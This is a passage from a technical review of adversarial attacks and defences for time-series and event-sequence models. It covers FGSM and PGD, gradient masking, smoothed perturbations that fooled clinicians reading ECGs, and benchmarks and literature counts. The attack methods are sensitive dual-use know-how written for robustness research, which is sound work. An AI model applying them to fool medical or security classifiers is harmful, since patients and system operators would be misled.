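# Defences against adversarial examples for time series and event sequences

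## What an adversarial example is when the input is a sequence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make the model switch from a correct label to a wrong one. Researchers had fooled simple spam filters this way by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

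Many models take sequences instead of images, such as the voltage trace of an electrocardiogram (ECG), the readings of a factory sensor, a patient's hospital record or the list of calls a program makes, and they are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) shows a network that correctly recognises a spectrograph reading of Robusta coffee beans but labels it as the more valuable Arabica after a small change to the curve. Most work on defences, however, was developed for images. The NIST taxonomy's list of the most common data types in the field includes images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity and tabular data, but not time series. Much of the work on images still applies to sequences, but the idea of a "small" change transfers least well.

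### The definition and the threat model

Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its true label and $f$ for the model. In the definition that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y .$$

Here $D$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Some authors also require that the model classify $x$ correctly, so that mistakes it would have made anyway don't count as successful attacks.

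The usual choices for $D$ are the $L_p$ norms. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any entry, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, and $L_0$ is the number of entries that differ. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues use this definition unchanged for a time series of $T$ real values.

The definition assumes that a change within the budget does not alter the true class. If an attacker changes a healthy heart trace so much that it now shows a disorder, classifying it as disordered is correct. The assumption is rarely in doubt for faint changes to photographs, but it needs to be justified for sequences.

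A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of error matters. Malware writers want their programs to pass as harmless, and nobody gains from making a harmless program look malicious. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that people who propose defences usually test them against untargeted attacks, because a model that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones.

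In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or attacks a substitute model and hopes that the result transfers to the real one. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the trained weights. Following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, Carlini and colleagues require defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep something replaceable secret, such as random numbers generated afresh for each use, but not the method itself.

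The attacker's access matters more for sequences than researchers usually recognise. Most studies assume, often without saying so, that the attacker can edit the model's input features directly. But someone who tampers with an electrode changes the signal before the recorder filters and resamples it. A billing clerk can add a diagnosis code but perhaps not alter a laboratory value. When a model scores a live stream, the attacker cannot revise samples the model has already used.

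### FGSM and PGD

The standard attacks use the model's loss $L$, a number that is large when the output is wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every entry, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step of full size in that direction:

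$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and corrects after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. With an $L_\infty$ budget, $\Pi$ simply clips each entry to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Other norms call for a different step direction in place of the sign. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do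 much better. Their evidence comes from two sets of small images.

A linear model shows why such small changes can matter. Take a 10-second heart trace at 300 samples a second, 3,000 numbers in all, and a score that multiplies each sample by a weight and adds up the products. Let the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, and let the attacker change each sample by at most 0.02. The best move is to push every sample by the full 0.02, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every push then raises the score, and the total is

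$$0.02 \times 3{,}000 \times 0.01 = 0.6 .$$

A trace that scored 0.4 below the decision threshold now scores 0.2 above it, though no sample has changed by more than 0.02. This illustrates Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs even when the largest change to any one input stays fixed.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of exactly 0.01 and the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift is $0.02 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3{,}000}$, or about 0.011, roughly a fifty-fifth of what the attacker achieves. So a model that copes well with sensor noise may still be easy to attack. Shortening the series from 3,000 samples to 24 reduces the attacker's maximum shift to 0.0048. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested real networks on 85 data sets and found that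 the one with the shortest series (24 points) was the second hardest to attack, which they also attribute to its length.

Deep networks are not linear, though, so the linear example shows how many tiny changes can add up but does not fully explain why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an input and its FGSM counterpart typically lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

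### What counts as small

The rule for images lets every pixel value change by up to $\epsilon$. It works adequately because pixels share one scale, lie on a fixed grid and are always present, and because people barely notice faint noise spread over a whole picture. Sequences lack some or all of these properties.

**Regularly sampled signals** are the closest to images. ECGs, brain recordings and machine sensors produce one or more channels of numbers at a fixed rate, and FGSM and PGD run on them without modification. But in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) found that PGD with a per-sample bound leaves square-wave artefacts that no heart produces. Clinicians comparing these traces with the originals picked out the altered one 95% of the time. The researchers then smoothed the perturbation by averaging each point with its neighbours, and optimised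 the smoothed version directly. This reduced the clinicians' accuracy to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Only two specialists judged the traces, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is wide.

The same two specialists also checked whether the true class had stayed the same, and on average judged that it had in 246.5 of 250 pairs. Few studies of sequences test this assumption. *ECGadv* (2019) also supports measuring smoothness. People comparing altered curves modestly preferred a smoothness measure, giving it 59.67% of their votes against a variant that also used the $L_2$ norm.

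A per-sample bound is also too strict about small shifts in time. The 1 in the series (0,1,0,0,0) comes one step earlier than in (0,0,1,0,0), and the series are otherwise the same. Their Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and the largest single change is 1, the full height of the spike. At 300 samples a second, that step lasts about 3 milliseconds. Dynamic time warping (DTW) is a distance that allows for such shifts. It pairs the points of two series in order, lets a point in one series pair with several consecutive points in the other, and uses the pairing with the smallest total difference. Here the first two zeros of one series pair with the single leading zero of the other, the spikes pair with each other, and the remaining zeros pair with zeros, so the DTW distance is 0.

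DTW suits tasks where shape matters and timing does not, so it is not always the better budget. Doctors read heart rhythm partly from the gaps between beats, and irregular gaps are a sign of atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. An attacker could lengthen the flat segments between beats, and so make a regular rhythm irregular, with almost no increase in DTW distance. The correct diagnosis would then have changed, so the altered recording would not be an adversarial example. Researchers who use DTW should explain why timing does not matter in their task.

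**Patient records** differ even more from images. An electronic health record (EHR) holds a patient's visits, diagnoses, measurements and treatments. Modellers often arrange it as a table of features by time points, and the number of time points varies between patients. *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) notes that the features are of different kinds and tolerate different amounts of change. For example, a one-unit change in heart rate is negligible, but a one-unit change in potassium level can be an emergency. The paper also notes that changing a recent entry may affect the prediction more than changing an old one.

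An $L_\infty$ attack spreads small changes over the whole table, which makes little medical sense. Sun and colleagues give the example of an attack that adds both hypertension and heart failure to the record of a patient who had neither. This gives the patient a new illness, so it is hardly a small perturbation. They therefore penalise the $L_1$ size of the change, which drives most entries of the perturbation to exactly zero. The few remaining changes tend to be larger than in a dense attack.

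Missing entries are a further problem because a norm on values doesn't define the distance between a potassium reading of 4.1 and a blank. Models usually need the blanks filled in, and an attack on the filled-in table then changes values for measurements that nobody took. A real attacker could add a test, delete one or change its date. Whether a test took place is also informative, because clinicians order tests when something worries them. A sensible budget for records would have to count these edits separately from changes in value.

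**Event logs** are time-ordered lists of discrete events, such as the steps of a business process or the calls a program makes. An event can't be changed by a fractional amount. A model may represent each event as a vector, which a gradient attack can change slightly, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any event. The natural measure of a change's size is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Carlini and colleagues make a related suggestion, preferring $L_0$ to $L_\infty$ for binary features.

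Even the number of edits is a poor guide to how much a sequence's meaning has changed. Deleting the approval step from a payment process turns a compliant case into a violation with a single edit, while inserting a hundred calls that do nothing into a malicious program leaves it just as malicious. The attacker needs a sequence that could occur and that still serves the attacker's purpose. Vassilev and colleagues cite two network security studies which found that attacks designed for continuous data produce infeasible examples when the data must obey rules. Event logs raise the same difficulty.

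### The families of defence

Adversarial training means training the model on adversarial examples generated as training goes along. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem over the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right).$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the results. The robustness gained depends on $S$. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that training on $L_\infty$ examples alone gives only limited robustness under other distances. This limitation is serious for sequences, because a model trained against per-sample shifts may gain no robustness to shifts in time. The method also requires extra computation and usually lowers clean accuracy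 (accuracy on unaltered inputs).

A constrained architecture limits by design how sharply the output can respond to the input. The usual measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* cites reports that link large local Lipschitz constants to adversarial instability, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification* applies Lipschitz constraints to models that classify heart traces. A tight limit can also make the model less responsive to differences that matter.

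Detectors flag suspicious inputs before anyone uses the model's output, without changing the model. An attacker then has to fool both the detector and the model, but the NIST taxonomy cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a defence that classifies them correctly.

Purification cleans the input first, for instance by filtering it or passing it through a network trained to reconstruct normal data. It appeals to people who work with signals because they already filter their data. But a filter that removes jagged noise would probably leave much of a smooth perturbation, like those of Han and colleagues.

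A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's output on a given input. Formal verification provides this proof by analysing the network's computation mathematically, which requires a lot of computation for large networks. Randomised smoothing instead takes a vote over the model's outputs on many noisy copies of the input. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which is about models that handle images and text together, finds no defence that satisfactorily combines scale, proof and practical robustness.

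### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Adaptive attacks matter because a defence can stop the standard attacks without removing any adversarial examples.

In the heart-trace example, suppose a defender rounds every sample to the nearest 0.05 before computing the score. A tiny change to a sample now almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. But if an attacker pushes every sample by 0.02 in the right direction, as before, about 40% of them cross a rounding boundary. Each of those moves by a full 0.05, which averages out at 0.02 per sample. The score still shifts by about 0.6, so rounding only stops gradient-based methods from finding the attack.

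This is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues describe three sources of it: operations with no usable gradient, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. For rounding, which has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the defence normally in the forward pass and treats it as the identity function in the backward pass. In the example, this recovers the weights exactly. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. For vanishing or exploding gradients, the attacker uses a change of variables.

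Gradient masking can arise by accident in sequence models. Binning laboratory values, filling gaps by rule and looking up event codes in a table all interrupt the gradient. A recurrent network processes a series one step at a time, so a series of 3,000 steps becomes a very deep computation, which can also make gradients unreliable. A developer may therefore mask gradients unintentionally and then find that the model appears robust.

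Athalye and colleagues suspect gradient masking if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random search finds examples that gradients miss. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, and raising the budget should raise the success rate. These checks take little effort, and a robustness claim made without them deserves some suspicion.

Testing a defence only against attacks designed without knowledge of it is therefore weak evidence that it works. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to such attacks a bare minimum, since existing attacks were tuned on earlier defences and may fail on a new one even if it isn't robust. Adaptive tests don't guarantee robustness either. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, almost all of which had been tested adaptively in their original papers. They conclude that adaptive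 testing can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. *Position* (2025) lists loose testing among the obstacles to progress even on small perturbations.

### What each kind of study can show

A review can show what researchers have tried, on which data and with which tests, but it cannot make up for weak experiments, even when it covers many of them on the same method.

One successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists, provided that the altered input stays within the budget, keeps its true class and could reach the model in the assumed way. A failed attack is much less informative, because the fault may lie with the attack, including bugs in its software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed attack tools can invalidate the robustness claims built on them.

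A defence experiment measures robust accuracy, the accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack. This is an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy within the attack's budget, because a stronger attack might lower it further. A proof gives a lower limit. If the best attack on a model leaves 60% of its answers correct, and proofs certify correct answers on 35% of the same test inputs, the worst-case accuracy is between 35% and 60%. A proof covers every attack, including those not yet invented, but only within the budget and under the distance it was made for. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that attacks on certified defences also exist. A sound proof rules out any successful attack within its budget, so these attacks must use changes that exceed the budget under the chosen distance but still look harmless. This limitation matters for sequences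 because it is so unclear which distance to choose.

Only field observation provides evidence of what attackers actually do. In one case from the NIST taxonomy, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. A lack of such reports is weaker evidence, because an altered sensor stream that fools the model may look like ordinary data to people too.

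## Reviews and counts of the literature, for images and for sequences

### The record for images

Image defences have failed outside testing so often that a claim of robustness means little until someone other than the designers has attacked the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the other two used adversarial training. Under the defenders' own threat models, they broke six of the seven gradient-masking defences completely and the other partly. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020.

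Results were also hard to compare, because each team chose its own attack, step size and number of steps. In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they use. The third searches for the nearest input that the model classifies differently. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help the attack. An input counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

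One of the two PGD losses counters a simple form of gradient masking. Suppose a model gives raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 to three classes, and the true class comes first. Multiplying every score by 20 gives 100, 40 and 20, which leaves the model's answer unchanged. But the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, shrinks by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and rounding errors can then spoil it. The difference of logits ratio removes the effect of scale:

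$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. In the example, the loss is $-3/4$ before the multiplication and $-60/80$, the same value, after it. The ratio is undefined for models with only two classes because the denominator requires a third. Many clinical models have only two classes, such as those that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. AutoAttack would need changes before it could fully test such a model.

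Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published models and almost always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says they tested more than 50 models and describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack built differently, matches AutoAttack's performance on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. This agreement makes it less likely that the scores reflect a quirk of one tool.

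RobustBench excludes most defences that use randomness or run an optimisation at test time, because these techniques can mask gradients. A purifier that searches for a clean version of each input would not qualify. According to a copy of its documentation in the open-source catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the project makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees. It also invites adaptive attacks from outsiders, to stop designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack.

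A recent defence shows why the invitation is needed. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a module that classifies an image by its distance to typical examples of each class. The module builds some of those examples from the network's own first guess, so a tiny change to the input can abruptly change the module's behaviour, and ordinary gradient attacks fail. Wang warns that a naive test would make the defence look safer than it is, and instead runs AutoAttack through several substitute models. This is better practice than most of the 2018 designers followed, but Wang still designed both the defence and the test.

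*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 analysis of RobustBench, lists MeanSparse, a model by Amini and colleagues, as the most robust on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy is 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. The 98 models on that track average 53.44% robust accuracy, and none is dated later than 2024.

A chart caption in the same paper gives the top robust accuracy on this track as 64%, which contradicts the text. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because an older copy of the leaderboard already has a best score of 71.07%, from a model published in 2023. Carlini used this copy in *Initial Query* as test material for a language model. Its top two models were each trained on 50 million extra synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

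Bunzel compared the defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones and found that the defended models' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average. Across all four RobustBench tracks, only two defended models had higher clean accuracy than their undefended counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture instead of the same one, so individual gaps are approximate.

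### A 2026 count for time series

*Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a preprint posted in January without peer review, gives a detailed count for sequences. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. The reviewers began with 847 records, removed 156 duplicates, screened the other 691 by title and abstract, read 279 in full and kept 127, all dating from 2019 to 2025.

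| Group of papers | Number |
|---|---|
| Time-series classification and human activity recognition | 42 |
| Attacks on reinforcement learning | 23 |
| WiFi and radar sensing | 18 |
| Recognition of movement from body skeletons | 15 |
| Defences | 15 |
| Medical and financial series | 14 |

The groups add up to exactly 127, so each paper appears in only one. A defence for heart traces is therefore counted as either a defence paper or a medical paper, so the true number of defence papers may be higher than 15. The preprint's discussion of medical series cites seven studies, four on heart traces, of which three propose defences, and three on brain recordings. None of the seven concerns patient records.

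The search could explain that absence. The listed terms include "accelerometer", "gyroscope" and "WiFi sensing", but not ECG, EEG, health records or event logs. The reviewers searched engineering databases, general publishers' collections and arXiv, but not PubMed, the main index of medical research. They also required each paper to propose a new attack or defence. As written, this rule excludes papers that only re-test someone else's defence, and such papers did the most to correct the published record on image defences.

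The preprint scores the realism of each study's threat model from 1 to 3, with a mean of 1.7. A study scores 1 if the attacker edits the model's input directly and without physical limits, 2 if the digital changes stay within physical limits such as a sensor's range, and 3 if the researchers carried out the attack physically. The low mean fits the concern that most attackers in this literature have access that few real attackers would have.

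The exact figure is doubtful, however. Elsewhere the preprint sorts the same number of studies by how far they validated their attacks, using nearly the same definitions: 89 purely digital, 21 digital with physical limits, and 17 with hardware or in the field. Scoring those groups 1, 2 and 3 gives

$$\frac{89 \times 1 + 21 \times 2 + 17 \times 3}{127} \approx 1.43,$$

with a median of 1, whereas the preprint reports a median of 2. Either the reviewers applied the two scales differently or one of the tables contains errors. Readers can't settle the matter from the reference list. It has 126 entries, several of them data sets and earlier surveys, so it cannot include all 127 papers in the count.

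### The reported losses under adaptive attack

The same preprint has a table that looks like the sequence counterpart of the image re-tests. It lists the performance of seven defences under standard and adaptive attacks, with losses of 6 to 23 percentage points. The abstract presents this range as a finding, but the text calls the results preliminary and gives no details of who ran the experiments, on which data or with what budget.

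Some of the comparisons also change more than one thing at a time. Adversarial training for activity recognition drops from 65% to 42%, but the "adaptive" attack in that row uses a larger perturbation budget, so an unknown part of the 23-point loss comes from the budget rather than from adapting to the defence. The smallest loss, from 68% to 62%, is for a certified defence, but the attacks in that row go beyond the certified radius, where the certificate does not apply. Until someone publishes the set-up, the 6-to-23-point range should not count as a measurement.

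The preprint also proposes a remedy called T-AutoAttack, which would keep AutoAttack's four components but adapt them to time series, for instance by keeping perturbations smooth or measuring them with DTW. It would add attacks for motion sensors, WiFi, radar, skeletons and reinforcement learning, but none for heart traces, brain recordings, patient records or event logs. The preprint does not state whether T-AutoAttack produced any of the figures in its table of losses.

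### What health reviews count

In the peer-reviewed *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) looked for every sense in which researchers call a medical model robust, including resistance to noise, missing data and a change of hospital. They searched in March 2023, found 8,585 records and included 274 studies. Because one study can test several models or kinds of data, they split the studies into 526 applications.

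The review reports adversarial attacks in 22% of 167 image applications and 7% of 41 applications that use physiological signals. It doesn't give the number of studies, but these percentages correspond to 36 or 37 image applications and 3 signal applications. Another study attacked clinical notes by replacing medical terms and other words or by removing adverbs.

In the review, adversarial attacks appear only with deep learning, in 15% of 269 applications, which means 40 or 41. Images, signals and notes account for at least 40 of these, which leaves at most one for all other data, including the 82 applications based on clinical data. Robustness to missing data was a more common topic among those 82 applications, and 20% of them dealt with it.

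Balendran and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the attacks, which are designed to leave the data looking unchanged and so suit images and heart traces better than tables. This may well explain which data researchers have studied, but it gives no reason to think that models of patient records are harder to fool.

Two other reviews deal with signals from the body. Wu and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed attacks and defences in physiological computing, which includes brain-computer interfaces and identification by body signals. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, survey the security of devices that read from or act on the brain. They conclude that security research lags well behind the devices and name EEG systems as a main focus of the work so far.

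Bagley and colleagues aimed to map the ways into a device, from the supply chain and firmware to cloud servers and machine-learning models. Their review is not a count of adversarial-example studies, but it bears on the realism problem. Most digital experiments assume that the attacker has direct access to the model's inputs. Someone who replaces a device's firmware, for example, could plausibly gain that access and alter the signal before any model receives it, but this would require a much harder break-in.

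### How selection shapes the totals

The two counts differ partly because they include different papers. Balendran and colleagues based their search on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and they acknowledge that terms such as "vulnerability" might have found other studies. They also excluded papers that only propose a new way to design adversarial examples. The January 2026 preprint includes such papers, but its search has no term for health records.

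Both reviews can easily miss the same paper. The attack on patient records by Sun and colleagues dates from 2018, a year before the period the preprint covers, and the medical review could have excluded it as a pure attack paper. An empty category in either review is therefore weak evidence that no such work exists. Checking would require a search that combines terms for adversarial attacks with terms for patient records or event logs, and that includes attacks, defences and re-tests.

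Among preprints, the 2026 reviewers favoured those with more than 10 citations, which works against recent papers. They acknowledge that published studies probably over-represent successful attacks and effective defences. Negative results, such as a defence that its own designers broke and then abandoned, may never appear in a database.

### Many papers, one weak test

Even a complete search would not show whether the defences had been tested well. Suppose twenty teams each propose a defence and test it with the same ten-step PGD attack. If every model rounds its inputs, which hides its gradient from the attack, all twenty teams will report success. A review would count twenty positive studies, although a single attack that gets around the rounding might defeat all the defences. The image literature had a milder version of this problem, which became clear when AutoAttack reduced the accuracy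 of dozens of models below their published figures.

Quality scores may not reflect whether a defence was tested against strong attacks. The preprint gives full marks for rigour to studies with several data sets, several models, ablations (runs that leave out one component at a time) and significance tests, regardless of how strong the attack was. A study that tested a defence on ten data sets, but only against FGSM, could therefore score 3 out of 3.

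In *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) trained models on chest X-rays together with written reports, then attacked them with FGSM, PGD and changes to the wording. They conclude that models with both kinds of input resist attacks better than models with one. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect model.

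One of their models makes separate predictions from the X-rays and the text and then combines them. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM lowered its score from 93.73 to 79.05, while PGD with ten steps lowered it only to 83.51. When a one-step attack lowers the score more than a many-step one, this can suggest gradient masking, though a badly set-up attack can produce the same result. The X-ray part alone fell to zero under both attacks, so the combined model may seem resistant partly because the attack failed to get through the final combining step. An adaptive attack on that step would help show which explanation is right.

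### Shared tests by domain

Shared tests matter more than the number of papers, because they let outsiders compare defences and find the ones that fail. The table below shows what the reviews and image studies above establish for each kind of data. "Not established" means these sources contain no evidence either way, though a dedicated search could still find some.

| Domain | Shared benchmark | Standard attack suite | Public leaderboard | Independent re-tests |
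|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | RobustBench | AutoAttack | RobustBench | Nine defences in 2018, thirteen in 2020, and more than 50 models with AutoAttack |
| General series | RobustBenchHAR, for skeleton data; the UCR Archive supplies shared data only | T-AutoAttack, as a proposal | Not established | Losses for seven defences, with no stated set-up |
| Heart and brain signals | One for EEG; PhysioNet 2017 supplies shared heart data only | Not established | Not established | The EEG benchmark compares nine defences; adaptive testing not established |
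| Patient records | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Event logs | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Two of the entries for sequences come close to what exists for images. According to its preprint, RobustBenchHAR combines seven models, ten attacks and three data sets but only two defences, so it is better suited to ranking attacks than defences. The EEG benchmark is closer to RobustBench because it compares nine defences, on three network designs and two data sets. Its value depends on whether the attacks were adapted to each defence.

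The UCR Archive (128 data sets of single-channel series) and PhysioNet 2017 (short heart recordings) give researchers common data. Neither specifies which attack or budget to use, so two teams can test on the same data and still report robust accuracies that are not comparable.

Several common activity-recognition datasets also have many time windows but few people: nine in PAMAP2, ten in MHealth and four in Opportunity. The preprint proposes fixed splits that keep each person's data in either training or testing, which is sensible because people move differently. But under its split, the test data for Opportunity comes from one person. Robust accuracy measured on that data could change considerably with a different person, even if the model, attack and budget stayed the same.

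## Attack experiments: what a defence has to withstand

Most kinds of sequence still have no shared set of test attacks, so the best guide to what a defence must withstand is the attacks researchers have already carried out. Attacks on general time series mostly reuse methods developed for images. Attacks on heart traces, brain recordings and patient records differ from image methods in four ways. The changes can be smooth enough to look physiological, can affect only a few values, do more damage at some time steps than at others, and must leave the record medically plausible. Researchers have also attacked forecasting models, event sequences and the explanations of a model's predictions.

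### Image methods on general time series

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a residual network, a standard deep design, on each of the 85 data sets then in the UCR Archive. They attacked each network with FGSM and with the basic iterative method (BIM), a multi-step attack much like PGD, changing each time point by at most 0.1. On average, FGSM lowered accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%. On one data set, Ham, BIM lowered accuracy from 80% to 21%. Accuracy fell on every data set except the smallest, where it was only 30% before the attacks.

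A change of 0.1 may be faint in one data set and obvious in another, so these averages are better evidence of how widespread the weakness is than of how severe it is. Three of the six data sets hardest to attack contain simulated series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people design simulated classes to look different, so a small change cannot turn one into another. If so, a defence tested mainly on simulated data may look more effective than it is.

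Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, attacked two kinds of classifier on 18 data sets with 2 to 28 channels each. One was a convolutional network. The other was an older kind of classifier, which gives a new series the label of the nearest training series under DTW and has no gradient for an attacker to follow. They therefore trained a small "student" network to imitate its answers, and a second network to turn any series into one that fools the student. In the black-box version, the student learns only from the labels that the target outputs. Once trained, the second network needs one pass per series, which is little enough computation for a portable device.

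Across the 18 data sets, the white-box attack produced 3,018 adversarial examples against the convolutional network and 858 against the DTW classifier. The black-box attack produced 245 and 1,015, respectively. Harford and colleagues conclude that the DTW classifier is more robust, but the white-box comparison is uneven because they attacked the convolutional network directly and could attack the DTW classifier only through a student model. In the black-box tests, where they attacked both through a student model, they produced about four times as many adversarial examples against the DTW classifier.

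Even that comparison is rough, because the experiment set no fixed limit on the size of the change to an input. The attack network balanced success against the size of the change, and its changes to the DTW classifier's inputs tended to be larger. The paper also reports that both models were vulnerable on all 18 data sets, but for a few data sets this claim is based on only one or two adversarial examples.

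### Smooth changes that look like physiology

Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a 2017 competition for classifying heart rhythms. The data were 8,528 recordings, each made with a single pair of electrodes and lasting 9 seconds to about a minute. The network was 88% accurate on the tenth of the recordings kept for testing. Han and colleagues tried to make it label atrial fibrillation as normal and give any wrong label to the other recordings.

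Their attack optimises a hidden signal $\theta$ and adds a blurred version of it to the recording:

$$x' = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \theta * K_i .$$

Each $K_i$ is a bell-shaped set of weights covering 5 to 19 neighbouring samples, and $*$ means taking the weighted average at every point. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly. In the examples shown, the network assigned 100% confidence to the wrong diagnosis.

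In a reading test covering 100 pairs of smoothed and original traces, two specialists picked out the altered trace 62% of the time on average. The specialist in the heart's electrical activity scored 65% and the other doctor 59%. If each read all 100 pairs, someone guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the second doctor may have been guessing, while the first probably noticed something.

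The weights in each $K_i$ are positive and add up to one, so blurring cannot make any entry larger than the largest entry of $\theta$. Han and colleagues held $\theta$ to the same $L_\infty$ limit as their ordinary PGD attack, so the smooth examples stay within the same limit as the jagged ones. A model robust to every change within that limit would resist both. But a defender who trains and tests only on ordinary PGD examples sees few smooth ones, and could easily mistake resistance to jagged changes for resistance to all changes of that size.

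Filtering has a similar weakness. Suppose a filter replaces each sample with the average of five neighbours. A perturbation that alternates between +10 and −10 shrinks to ±2, but one that stays at +10 for 50 samples passes through unchanged except at its ends. At 300 samples a second, 50 samples last a sixth of a second, about as long as parts of a heartbeat. A filter that removed the constant perturbation would therefore also damage the evidence for the diagnosis.

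Random noise may not help much either. When Han and colleagues added noise to their adversarial examples and smoothed the perturbation again, they still got adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked. The smoothing also shrinks the noise, so this was a fairly weak test. Still, it suggests that the attacks find broad regions of misclassified inputs, and that a little random noise will not always move an example out of them.

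*ECGadv* reports a higher success rate, 99.9%, for targeted attacks that penalise roughness directly. Its measure is the variance of the steps between neighbouring values of the perturbation $\delta$:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \text{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}) .$$

A perturbation that raises the entire trace by a constant scores zero because it leaves the shape intact. The paper also considers defending against fraud by comparing a new heart trace with the patient's earlier ones. This could expose someone who submits another person's recording, but it works less well against an adversarial example, which keeps most of the patient's own pattern.

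### Attacks prepared in advance

On a live signal, the attacker has to add the perturbation before knowing exactly what it will be added to. One solution is a universal perturbation, a single fixed signal that the attacker computes from sample recordings and then adds to every new input. It solves

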